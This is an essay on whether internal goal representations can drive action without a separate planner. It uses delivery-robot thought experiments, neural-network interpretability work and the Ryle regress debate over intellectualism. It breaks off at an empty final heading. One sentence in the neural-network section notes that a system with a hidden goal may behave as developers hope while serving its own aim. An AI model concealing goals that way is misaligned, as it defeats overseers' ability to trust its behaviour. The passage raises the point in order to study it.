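# Whether Internal Goal Representations Can Drive Action Without a Separate Planner

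## What would it mean for a goal to drive action without a planner?

A goal representation is an internal state of a person, animal or machine that stands for an outcome and whose content helps determine what its owner does. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much such a state can do by itself. In one familiar account, the goal is stored in memory until a planner uses it. A planner is a process that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results before the system acts. In other accounts, the goal shapes behaviour directly, without any comparison of options. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the dispute its best-known form in the 1940s, when he argued that explaining intelligent action by inner consultation leads to an infinite regress. The dispute has since returned in work on artificial neural networks, because researchers have no settled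 method for telling whether a trained network contains goals.

### One errand, three robots

An engineer could use at least three designs for a delivery robot that has to take a parcel from an office building's mail desk to room 12.

The reflex robot runs on fixed reactions. It follows the left-hand wall, goes round anything in the way, and stops at a blue door. In this building the only blue door along that wall belongs to room 12, so the robot delivers the parcel there. But nothing inside the robot represents room 12. If someone repaints the door, the robot rolls past it, and the only way to send it to room 7 instead is to rewrite its rules.

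The steering robot has a controller with two inputs, the robot's present position and a label, "room 12". The output is the next turn. In its simplest version the controller is a table. With 40 junctions and 20 rooms the table has 800 entries, and at each junction the robot looks up the entry for that junction and that label. Change the label to "room 7" and the same robot in the same spot may turn the other way. It never compares two routes. (The engineer may well have compared routes when filling in the table, but that work was over before the robot set off.)

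The map robot has a map as well as the label. It searches the map for routes from where it is to room 12, compares their lengths, and sends the first turn of the shortest one to the wheels. This search is a separate planner because it is distinct from both the label and the machinery that turns the wheels, and it can find a route to any room on the map. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a learning system called PlaNet that works in much the same way. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, then uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict where each would lead and another learned model to estimate how much reward each would bring.

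On an ordinary day, an observer in the corridor sees all three robots do the same thing. Each has a disposition to end up at room 12 when it starts from the mail desk. A disposition is a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, whatever inside the robot produces it. Only the steering robot and the map robot also have a goal representation.

Each robot also follows a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes a policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. This notation doesn't specify how the action is chosen, so even the map robot has a policy, because its turns could be listed in a table that doesn't mention the search. The steering robot's table is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as a second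 input. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) writes this as π(a | s, φ(g)), where g is the goal and φ is a function that encodes it. On that paper's account, a good encoding keeps enough information about the goal to allow the best possible action and can drop anything irrelevant to reaching the goal. For example, a parcel robot's encoding must keep the position of room 12 but can drop the colour of its carpet.

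Whether the steering robot's label counts as a goal depends on what a goal requires, and writers disagree about that. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it plausible that even a thermostat has a goal, such as that the temperature be 70 degrees. A thermostat compares the measured temperature with the set one, but it never compares possible courses of action. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, put more weight on how goals combine with each other and with new knowledge about the world. They cite a test from animal psychology in which a rat learns to find water at one place in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat stops running to the old place after minimal training, that is evidence of a goal representation; if it keeps running there, its behaviour looks like habit.

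The steering robot would do only moderately well by that standard. It responds properly to a new label, but if a corridor is closed, its table still gives the turn that leads into it. The map robot finds another route as soon as its map shows the closure. Abel and Ho do not offer their properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, so the steering robot's failure need not disqualify its label.

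Ngo and colleagues tie goals more tightly to planning. They say a policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and they call those outcomes its goals. This usage suits their purpose of forecasting the risks of very capable systems, but treating it as the definition of a goal would rule out goals without planning by stipulation. The looser definition, on which a goal representation stands for an outcome and its content helps to determine action, leaves open whether a goal can drive action without planning.

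### No planning, or no separate part that plans

"Without a separate planner" can mean that no planning takes place at all. The steering robot, for example, takes in a goal and produces a turn without comparing routes. The phrase can also mean that planning takes place but no distinct component does it. The same machinery that holds the goal and issues the commands would then also compare the routes.

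The difference between having no separate planner and not planning is easy to miss in engineered systems, because engineers tend to build the planner as a recognisable block. MuZero, a game-playing program, applies a search algorithm to an explicit model of its environment. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no such block. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the level unsolvable with one wrong push. They counted the network as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They conclude that it does all three. If they are right, the network plans without a separate planner, so it is not an example of action without planning.

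Ngo and colleagues had already allowed that a single network could, in principle, plan if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly. The same evidence can therefore support one reading and count against the other. In an intermediate case, a network might contain an identifiable region that compares options, but only ever for one goal. That region would not be a separate planner, because a separate planner must be able to plan for whatever goal it receives.

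Whether a system acts without a planner also depends on where one draws its boundary. Poole and Mackworth (2010) describe a delivery robot whose control program has layers. The top layer holds a plan, which is a sequence of named locations, and passes the position of the current location to a middle layer. The middle layer steers left or right until the robot is within a threshold distance of that position, and the top layer then moves on to the next location. The middle layer by itself acts on a goal without planning, but the robot as a whole follows a plan, which the top layer holds but did not make.

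### Three things "drives" can mean

Saying that a goal drives an action may mean only that the goal is one of the action's causes. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) analyses this modest kind of claim using a house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. It was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together sufficed. In symbols, A is a condition of this kind for a result P when "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X suffices alone. For a left turn by the steering robot, A is the label "room 12" and X is everything else that has to be in place, such as the table, the robot's position at that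 junction, a charged battery and working motors. Y covers the other ways a left turn might have happened, such as someone taking over by remote control.

A stronger claim is that the goal's content determines which action follows. Something with content can have effects that don't depend on that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The note may have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the note's acoustic properties. Similarly, in a badly made robot, the chip that holds the label might run warm, and the heat might upset a sensor and make the robot veer left. The label would then have caused the turn, but a different label, such as "room 7", would have caused the same turn.

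Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed a counterfactual test for whether content matters. Roughly, a property of a cause is relevant to a property of its effect if the effect would not have had its property if the cause had not had its own. The label's content passes this test because a properly working steering robot would have turned right if the label had stood for room 7.

One worry about this test, for machines as well as minds, is that meaning may play no part in causing action. The label is a pattern of voltages, and the voltages move the wheels, so the robot would still turn left if the voltages stayed the same but had no meaning. LePore and Loewer reply that this stricter test would make physical properties irrelevant too, since the action would normally still follow if the decision stayed the same but its physical make-up varied. Louise Antony denied that the two cases are symmetrical,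 at least on the theory of mind that LePore and Loewer were defending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the worry as one that recurs across the whole debate. Without settling that debate, an engineer can ask the narrower question of whether the action changes to suit the new outcome when the state comes to stand for a different one.

No internal state can produce action without other machinery, so the strongest claim, that a goal suffices for action unaided, is false. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* illustrates this by dividing an agent into a body and a controller and specifying the controller by two functions. The function remember(s, p) takes the current contents of memory s and the current sensor reading p and returns the next contents of memory. The function command(s, p) takes the same pair and returns a command to the body. The memory may hold goals still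 to achieve, a model of the world, or just a place in a fixed list of instructions, but in every case it affects the body only through the command function.

Like a goal, a plan needs other machinery to produce action. The map robot's chosen route is an internal state, and it does not move the robot until something converts it into current at the motors. If needing such machinery meant that goals could not drive action, then plans could not drive it either. The open question is whether the machinery around a goal has to include a planner.

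### Weights, activations and stored goals

The question is harder for a neural network because nobody writes the label or the table by hand. A network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple transformation and passes the outcome on. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, which training sets and which stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the numbers the units produce for a particular input, so they change with each new input.

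In reinforcement learning, a network acts, a rule called the reward function scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Abel and Ho explain that theorists use the reward function to represent the agent's goal. But the reward function can exist only in the training program, and the trained network can run without it. The network itself may or may not contain anything that represents the rewarded outcome.

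A language model is a network trained to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Developers commonly train it further with rewards based on human judgements of its answers. With a suitable set-up, it can also act. For example, Arghal and colleagues gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a small maze in text form and had it move towards a goal square one step at a time.

A goal in such a system can be active, meaning it is present in current processing, or stored, meaning it persists in memory even when the system is not using it. In the layered delivery robot, the position it is steering towards is active, and the locations still to visit are stored. Chalmers makes the same distinction for beliefs and desires in general. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief is inactive. He suggests that in a neural network, activations would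 encode the active beliefs and desires, and weights the inactive ones. Stored goals are much harder to find in a network than in the delivery robot, whose list anyone can print out, because the weights underlie everything the network does, including reflexes.

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps clarify what a stored goal could contribute. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he writes that moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. An instruction in a prompt looks like a triggering cause, while a goal in the weights, if there is one, would be a structuring cause like the programming.

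Behaviour alone will often not show which of these a network has. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and that a system with some other goal may behave as its developers hope while that serves its own goal. Researchers therefore also examine the network's internal state. A probe is a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the network's internal state, made to see how its behaviour changes. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues that used both on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could read which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black piece on one square registered as white, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white piece there.

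The representation they had found described the current state of the board and included nothing about how the board ought to end up. For Chalmers the difference is crucial, since a system that represents a war as having broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. Similarly, a robot on its way to room 7 will have activations that represent room 12 as it passes the sign on that door. A probe might detect that representation while the robot is still going to room 7.

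## What is Ryle's regress, and does it refute intellectualism?

People, too, can represent something without acting on it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) describes a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays stupidly because he can't apply them.

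Ryle thought this player lacks knowledge of how to do something, and that no further knowledge of facts would make up for it. The opposing view, intellectualism, holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. For an intellectualist, knowing how to swim is knowing some truth about swimming, typically that such-and-such is a way to do it. Ryle's view was orthodox for decades, until Stanley and Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that.

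The dispute over intellectualism bears on goals because knowing a truth and having a goal are both inner states that have to affect what the body does. If knowing a truth could affect action only through a further act of consulting and applying that truth, having a goal might require such an act too.

### What Ryle was attacking

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a practical act is intelligent only because an inner act of considering propositions (statements that can be true or false) accompanies and steers it. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks, and a chess player runs through the relevant rules before he moves.

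Ryle objected that people can also consider propositions well or badly. If an act is intelligent only when an intelligent act of considering comes before it, then that act of considering needs another before it, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world where no one has money and everyone hopes to borrow some.

The lecture contains another regress, about how the result of considering is carried into movement. Whatever does this must respond to propositions, as thought does, and push the body into action, as impulses do. But according to the legend, those two roles are incompatible. The go-between therefore has to be split into a part that considers, a part that executes and a part that connects them, and the connecting part has the same problem. A separate planner can look like this kind of go-between, since it takes in a goal and outputs a command.

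Ryle avoided the regress by holding that to act intelligently is to do one thing in a certain manner, not to go through two stages. In *The Concept of Mind*, he imagined a foreigner at a cricket match who has watched the bowling, batting and wicket-keeping, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do those jobs.

Cath (2008), in *A Practical Guide to Intellectualism*, reads the attack on the legend as a dilemma. If the prior act of considering has to be intelligent, the series never ends. If it doesn't have to be, considering the right propositions doesn't guarantee an intelligent act, because a chess player might think of the right maxim at the right moment and not see how to apply it. Cath thinks the dilemma defeats the legend as a definition of intelligent action. The dilemma leaves open the weaker claim that some act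 of considering, intelligent or not, precedes every intelligent act.

A larger difficulty is that one can be an intellectualist without believing the legend, because intellectualism is a theory of what knowledge-how is, while the legend is a theory of what makes actions intelligent. Cath says that Ryle never explicitly stated a regress argument against intellectualism. That seems slightly too strong, since Ryle did claim in his 1946 lecture that reducing knowing how to apply truths to knowing extra truths would set up an infinite process. But he never laid out the premises, and later philosophers who tried to do so have produced several different arguments.

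### The contemplation regress

Stanley and Williamson reconstructed Ryle's argument in order to show where it fails. As Cath sets it out, it has three premises:

1. Intellectualism: to know how to do something is to know that some proposition about doing it is true.
2. The action premise: anyone who does something employs knowledge of how to do it.
3. The contemplation premise: anyone who employs knowledge that a proposition is true contemplates that proposition.

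Suppose Hannah ties her shoelaces. By the action premise, she employs her knowledge of how to tie them. By intellectualism, this is knowledge of some proposition p₁ about a way to tie shoelaces, and by the contemplation premise she contemplates p₁. But contemplating p₁ is also something she does. She must therefore employ knowledge of how to contemplate p₁, which is knowledge of a further proposition p₂, and so she must contemplate p₂ as well. The same reasoning leads from p₂ to p₃ and onwards. To tie her laces, Hannah would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions. People do tie their laces, so at least one premise is false, and a follower of Ryle will blame intellectualism. (The argument also assumes that the series never loops. If contemplating p₃ were the very same act as contemplating p₁, Hannah would have only two things to contemplate.)

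The action premise is too broad. Hannah digests her lunch without knowing how to digest, and she could win a fair lottery by luck without knowing how to win lotteries. Stanley and Williamson therefore limit the premise to intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates this limit with an example from Ryle. A clown who tumbles on purpose employs knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who trips does not.

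Stanley and Williamson argue against the contemplation premise using a case that Carl Ginet described in 1975. Ginet knows that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing it, and he exercises this knowledge whenever he leaves the room. He does so automatically, without formulating that proposition or any other, aloud or in his mind. If this description is right, knowledge of a fact can guide action without the person first thinking about that fact. Their later paper *Skill* quotes the same passage to argue against associating automatic action with knowledge-how alone.

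A defender of the regress might answer that Ginet did contemplate the proposition, in a sense in which contemplating is no more intentional than digesting. Stanley and Williamson point out that the restricted action premise then doesn't apply to contemplating, so the series stops after one step. If contemplating is an intentional action, Ginet's case makes the contemplation premise false. They conclude that no reading of the two premises makes both plausible and still produces a regress.

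Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, disputes both parts of this reply. He argues that Hannah's digestive system digests her lunch, so digesting it isn't something she does. Winning the lottery isn't something she did either, because it happened to her after she bought a ticket, which she knew how to do. Neither case, then, is an action performed without knowledge of how to perform it. Noë also thinks Ginet's door example shows only that people aren't conscious of formulating propositions each time they act on what they know. An act can be unconscious and still intentional, so Ginet might have contemplated the proposition intentionally without being aware of it.

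Cath accepts that we might perform a hidden intentional act every time we open a door, but asks why anyone should believe that we do. That seems to me the right question to ask of any regress argument, since an intellectualist can reject an implausible premise. Such acts would be a bold psychological hypothesis, and Noë offers no evidence that they occur. Noë also doesn't claim to be defending Ryle's argument.

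According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think Ryle meant to show only what Ginet concluded, that people can act on knowledge without contemplating it. On that reading, Ginet's door example illustrates Ryle's point rather than threatening it.

Noë offers his own regress, about grasping propositions. To grasp a proposition about red things, a person needs the concept of red. If having a concept always meant grasping further propositions, nobody could grasp any proposition. At some point, he suggests, having the concept must consist in something like a disposition to apply it to things that look a certain way. This is plausible, but it threatens intellectualism only if such a disposition counts as knowledge-how. Noë thinks it does, because he equates knowing how to do something with being able to do it.

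Intellectualists deny that knowing how to do something requires the ability to do it. Stanley and Williamson describe a master pianist who has lost her arms and still knows how to play, although she can't. Noë replies that losing her arms is like losing her piano, since she keeps the ability and lacks only the conditions for using it. Whoever is right about the pianist, Cath observes that Noë's assumption that knowing how requires ability already contradicts intellectualism, so the regress adds nothing to the argument.

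### The employment regress

Cath builds a stronger argument by dropping contemplation altogether. He keeps intellectualism and adds one premise:

1. Intellectualism: to know how to do something is to know that some proposition about doing it is true.
2. The employment premise: anyone who employs knowledge that a proposition is true also employs knowledge of how to employ it, and these are two distinct states of knowledge.

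Suppose Ari swims, and in doing so employs his knowledge of how to swim. Intellectualism implies that he employs his knowledge that a certain stroke is a way to swim. The employment premise implies that he also employs knowledge of how to employ that knowledge. According to intellectualism, this is knowledge of another truth, about a way of using the truth about the stroke, so the employment premise applies again. Ari would need infinitely many pieces of knowledge to cross the pool. He doesn't have to think consciously of any of them, so Ginet's door is no longer an obvious counterexample. The regress does require the pieces of knowledge to be distinct, because if knowing a truth and knowing how to use it could be a single state, the series might contain only one member.

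Two of Ryle's characters make the employment premise look most plausible. One is the chess player, and the other, adapted from Lewis Carroll, is a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument and every rule his teacher adds, but still can't draw the conclusion. Both seem to have knowledge that they don't know how to use. But as Cath points out, such cases show at most that a lack of know-how sometimes stops people from using what they know. The premise requires further know-how to be at work every time anyone uses any knowledge successfully.

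Jason Stanley, in his 2011 book *Know How*, denies that using knowledge is an action of the relevant kind. On his view, people trigger representations automatically. When a driver sees a red light and brakes, her knowledge that the light is red has to become active, but she doesn't perform an act of activating it, so there is no further act she needs to know how to perform.

Robert Stalnaker's reply denies the gap between knowing and acting that the employment premise was meant to fill. The premise treats knowledge as inert until somebody uses it. Weatherson (2016), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, agrees with Stanley and Stalnaker that this is a mistake. Knowing something can partly consist in having active dispositions, not just in having information recorded in the brain. If someone never slowed down or hesitated at red lights, and never warned anyone else about them, people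 would begin to doubt that he knew what the lights meant.

This reply may seem to make Ryle's chess player impossible, since a man who never acts on his maxims wouldn't really know them. Ryle anticipated this and answered that the player might attend seriously to the right maxim at the moment he needs it and still not see how to follow it. The two positions are closer than they look, because a person can be disposed to use a piece of knowledge on many occasions and still fail to use it on a particular one.

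Critics also argue that Ryle's own view faces a regress. If employing knowledge of a truth takes further know-how, Stanley sees no principled reason why employing know-how shouldn't take further know-how too. Cath gives the example of Ari, who employs his knowledge of how to swim. Employing that knowledge is something Ari does, so by the unrestricted action premise he also employs knowledge of how to employ it, and so on without end. This derivation doesn't assume intellectualism, so everyone must allow that people sometimes use know-how directly, without further know-how. Anyone who allows this needs a reason for thinking that people can't use factual knowledge directly as well.

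Ryleans usually answer that know-how, unlike factual knowledge, can end a regress. Weatherson, following Jeremy Fantl, says that skills are dispositions and that nothing has to come between a disposition and its triggering. For example, a string disposed to sound middle C does so when someone strikes it. Löwenstein, in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*, likewise holds that a person can exercise an ability directly, without applying it.

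But if factual knowledge is partly a matter of dispositions, the intellectualist can also appeal to dispositions to stop the regress. Weatherson concedes this in principle. In a simple game with a few options, a player could consider them all, and knowledge might then stop the regress without any special skill. He thinks such cases are rare, because people constantly face more considerations than they could survey and need skill to bring the right ones to mind.

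Cath calls the employment regress inconclusive at best, though he has trouble finding a decisive counterexample to its main premise. One candidate is a native speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar, for instance that an English noun phrase can consist of a determiner, an adjective and a noun. Speakers use this information all the time, yet it would be odd to say that they know how to use it. Cath sets the example aside because philosophers dispute whether such a state is knowledge, since the speaker can't reflect on it and justification hardly seems to apply. That dispute matters much less for a question about goals, and the example is still useful there because it is a plausible case of an inner state that guides behaviour without anyone deliberately applying it.

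Cath adds that even a sound regress argument might not refute intellectualism. There are many ways to swim, and Ari may know one while someone else knows another. An intellectualist could hold that people know how to swim exactly when they know, of at least one way, that it is a way to swim. She could hold this without saying that Ari's knowledge of how to swim is the same state as his knowledge about a particular stroke. If the two states are different, it doesn't follow that Ari employs his knowledge about the stroke whenever he employs his know-how.

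### The intelligent-performance regress

Intellectualists escaped the contemplation regress by limiting the action premise to intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Weatherson with an argument that blocks this escape by talking about intelligent performances instead. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing does something intelligent, even though she didn't form an intention to remember. The premises are then:

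1. Intellectualism: to know how to do something is to know that some proposition about doing it is true.
2. The performance premise: anyone who does something intelligently manifests knowledge of how to do it.
3. The selection premise: manifesting knowledge of a truth, by bringing the right truth to bear on a situation, can itself be an intelligent performance that requires know-how of its own.

If the driver's remembering is intelligent, it manifests know-how. According to intellectualism, this know-how is knowledge of a truth, which she has to apply at the right moment. If she applies it intelligently, she manifests more know-how, and the same reasoning repeats. The regress is endless only if every step is intelligent. Löwenstein, who defends a closely related argument, therefore makes the stronger claim that anyone who acts intelligently on a piece of knowledge also applies it intelligently.

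An obvious reply is Stanley's claim that representations are triggered automatically. He allows that triggering a representation can go well or badly, but denies that anyone can do it intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson thinks this confuses being automatic with being neither clever nor stupid. Forgetting a friend's birthday is both automatic and stupid. Löwenstein gives the example of reading a street sign that catches one's eye. The reader doesn't intend to read it, but still exercises their knowledge of how to read.

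Weatherson's main example is Suzy, whose friend Billy asks whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited all their colleagues, including Jack, and parties Jack attends rarely go well. Suzy thinks for a minute, remembers that Jack is away in Ohio, and answers that the party will be a success. It was smart of her to think about where Jack was. Considering an alien invasion would have been stupid, and worrying about police raiding the wrong house would have been a lesser mistake. On Stanley's view, only Suzy's answer could be smart, and her thinking of Jack would just be her cognitive system working well. Weatherson doesn't see the difference, since he takes intelligence to be the good operation of the cognitive system.

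An intellectualist could accept all this and say that Suzy knows what is relevant to parties. Her knowledge might guide her attention directly, without her having to consult it. Weatherson thinks this view is coherent and avoids the regress, but he rejects it because people can know what is relevant and still fail to attend to it.

Alice, for example, has spent a lot of money on video-conferencing equipment that works badly. She knows that the money already spent is no reason to keep the equipment, but she can't stop thinking about it while deliberating, and she takes far longer than she should to buy a new system. Bob is working on a puzzle about functions from rational numbers to rational numbers. He knows that restating such puzzles in terms of ordered pairs of integers often helps, and would say so at once if asked. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he doesn't solve the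 puzzle.

Both have the knowledge they need but lack the skill of using it. Weatherson says they lack selective, top-down, automatic attention, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Ellen Fridland. He agrees that knowledge involves dispositions, but they differ from the ones skill involves. Bob counts as knowing the fact about ordered pairs because he uses it often enough, but he lacks the skill because the fact doesn't come to mind now, when it would help.

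The examples of Alice and Bob give good reason to think that intellectual skill is not identical to knowledge of what is relevant, but they are ordinary counterexamples that don't depend on an infinite regress. Weatherson allows that skills may often be caused by knowledge, or even partly consist of it. Bob could hardly have become a mathematician without learning many facts. Weatherson also makes no claim about knowledge-how as such, so an intellectualist about knowing how could accept everything he says about Alice and Bob by treating skill as something other than knowing how.

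Fridland, as Löwenstein reports, argues against the idea that a merely automatic mechanism could connect knowledge with action. Suppose a driver knows what to do when her car skids. If her knowledge is coarse-grained, such as that one should steer into the skid, the same truth applies to many drivers on many roads, and something has to fit it to this bend at this speed. If her knowledge is fine-grained, she knows a vast number of truths, each for a slightly different situation, and something has to pick the right one. In either case, Fridland argues, whatever does the fitting or picking must be intelligent.

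The steering robot suggests a limit to this argument. It finds the right entry in an extremely fine-grained table by simple matching. The matching is reliable but not intelligent in Löwenstein's sense, which requires the performer to understand the standards of the activity. Löwenstein finds it absurd to suppose that competent people adjust to particular cases without such understanding, and he may be right about people. But the robot shows that selecting the right response does not always require an intelligent selector, so a regress that starts from human intelligence needn't start in every system that acts on stored information.

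Another intellectualist answer to the intelligent-performance regress, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relies on two meanings of "manifest". An action can manifest knowledge because the knowledge guides it, or merely because the action is evidence of the knowledge, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. Remembering the blind spot might manifest the driver's know-how in this second sense. If so, the performance premise is true but doesn't produce a regress, because being evidence of something is not a further performance that could be clever or stupid.

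This stops the regress, but if knowledge doesn't guide the driver's remembering, something else must explain why she remembers at the right moment, and the intellectualist hasn't said what. Noë had already insisted in the argument about Ginet's door that the dispute is about what exercising knowledge consists in, not what entitles an observer to ascribe it. Anyone who wants to know what produces action will agree with him on that point.

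None of the three versions refutes intellectualism in general. The intelligent-performance version comes closest, because of the gap between knowledge and skill. Löwenstein thinks the regress does succeed, but he doesn't conclude, as Ryle does, that know-how comes first. He argues that reducing factual knowledge to know-how also leads to a regress, and that each kind of knowledge depends on the other.

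### The same argument about goals

The regress can be restated for goals by replacing the known truth with a goal representation:

1. The application premise: a system acts on a goal only if it first performs an act of applying that goal to its situation.
2. The further-goal premise: applying a goal is itself acting on a goal, and each goal in the resulting series is new.
3. The finite-capacity premise: no system can complete an endless series of acts before it acts.

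Suppose a delivery robot is to act on the label "room 12". Under the application premise, it must first apply the label. Under the further-goal premise, it does this in pursuit of another goal, getting the label applied. It must apply that goal too, in pursuit of a third, and so on without end, so it never moves. If anything ever acts on a goal, and the finite-capacity premise is true, then either the application premise or the further-goal premise is false.

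The philosophers in this dispute were writing about knowledge, but most of their positions also apply to goals. Ryle would reject the application premise, since he held that an intelligent act needs no separate mental act before it. He would also have been wary of treating a goal as an inner state, because he understood motives as dispositions. Ginet's door example counts against the same premise, provided that a wish to leave the room can guide action as automatically as knowledge about the knob. So does Stalnaker's view of knowledge, if having a goal also partly consists in being disposed to act.

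Stanley and Williamson can accept a modest version of the application premise, on which something has to trigger the goal. They would reject the further-goal premise, because triggering isn't an intentional action. Cath's doubts about the employment premise also apply to the further-goal premise, since examples of people failing to apply a goal wouldn't show that success always requires another goal. Weatherson and Fridland would reject the further-goal premise for a different reason. They think applying what one knows can be intelligent, but they attribute that intelligence to skill, which need not be a further goal that has to be applied. Noë's proposal that there are unconscious but intentional acts is the one that might help defend both premises, though he offered it only as a possibility.

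The restated regress doesn't rule out separate planners. When the map robot receives a label, its search runs because the engineer built it to run. The search applies the goal without first consulting another goal about how to search, so it avoids the regress just as the steering robot's table does. The regress returns only if someone describes the planner as a small agent that must work out what to do with the goal before it starts planning, because that agent would need a planner too.

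Planning also depends on something other than planning, as one of Weatherson's examples illustrates. Oscar Wilde is said to have wished aloud that he had made a certain remark, and the painter James Whistler replied that Wilde would. Whistler can't have compared every possible reply, because there are endlessly many. He must have started with a short list, perhaps of only one reply, and coming up with a good short list already takes skill. Chess players similarly examine only a few of their available moves. A planner that compares options needs some way to come up with them, and it can't always do that by first comparing all the alternatives.

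A theory of knowledge-how leaves open most of the question of whether a goal can drive action without a separate planner. Ryle's clown knows how to tumble even on days when he doesn't want to. Whether his know-how is knowledge of a fact about tumbling, as intellectualism holds, or a skill, as Ryle thought, we still have to ask what his aim of making the audience laugh contributes, and whether he has to compare possible tumbles before he falls.

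## Does a stored goal need something else to read it?

A person can know a rule and still not follow it, and a further rule about following rules may not help. Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) illustrates this difficulty. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). But he won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other (Z) until Achilles writes down that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). He accepts C too, then asks why he must now accept Z, so Achilles has to write that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The exchange repeats with each added premise, and months later the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

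Unlike the Tortoise, who is being difficult on purpose, Ryle's dull pupil is trying to learn. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He can recite this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle thought the teacher's mistake was to treat a rule of inference as one more fact. Knowing such a rule is knowing how to move from some facts to others, and people show that they know it by drawing valid conclusions and catching fallacies, as they did before Aristotle wrote any of the formulas down.

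A stored goal can fail to produce any action. Suppose an engineer puts the label "room 12" in a delivery robot's memory but forgets to install a controller. The robot stays at the mail desk. Adding a second entry that reads "if the label is room 12, go to room 12" won't move it, and neither will a third entry that says to obey the second. The robot needs some mechanism that acts on its entries, and another entry can't be that mechanism.

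According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualists reply to the story of the pupil that someone who accepts "p" and "if p then q" but isn't disposed to conclude q doesn't really understand "if", and so hasn't understood the premises. This reply relies on a disputed theory of meaning, on which grasping a word partly consists in being disposed to make certain inferences with it. But even if that theory is true, understanding the premises includes a readiness to do something, which is the point that matters for goals. In *Knowing how to reason logically*, Besson criticises Ryle's positive account, arguing that treating logical competence as a skill doesn't adequately explain how ordinary reasoners exercise it. If she is right, the pupil still needs something besides premises, but Ryle hasn't identified it.

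In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) applies Ryle's regress to flat-pack furniture. The instructions for an IKEA bed help only someone who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one. He accepts that people may sometimes act on inner representations, but concludes that doing so ultimately requires an ability simply to do things. The next question for someone trying to build a machine or explain a brain is what that ability could consist of.

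### Fodor's little man

The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered this question with a deliberately silly story in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). A little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone sets out to tie their shoes, the little man takes down a book on tying shoes and reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button marked with those words, which sets off wheels, cogs, levers and hydraulics that close the left hand on the lace. He works through the remaining instructions in the same way until he reaches the word "end", then puts the book back.

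Pressing the button turns the cogs, which have no book of instructions and don't need one. Turning them is an elementary operation, meaning that the system performs it without first looking up how. Grasping a shoelace may not be elementary, so Fodor considers adding a shop foreman in charge of grasping laces, who supervises workers that search for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers. The extra staff do no harm as long as every chain of command ends in elementary operations, such as the turning of cogs.

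Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent can't consciously reach. But the little man in Fodor's account has to read his instructions, and reading takes intelligence. Fodor admitted that the little man only stands in for whatever faculties apply information about tying shoes, and that he knew of no correct theory of those faculties. He thought the explanation lay in the instructions. His answer to the regress is incomplete until someone can replace the little man with such a theory.

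Fodor also accepted something close to Ryle's claim that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner. Fodor says the library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently. If speaking Latin well needed its own instructions, following those instructions well would need more, and Ryle's regress would begin again. "Well" describes how the little man performs, so he consults the same pamphlet whether he speaks well or badly. The quality of the performance therefore depends on the little man, the part of the story that Fodor couldn't yet explain.

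### Replacing the reader with simpler parts

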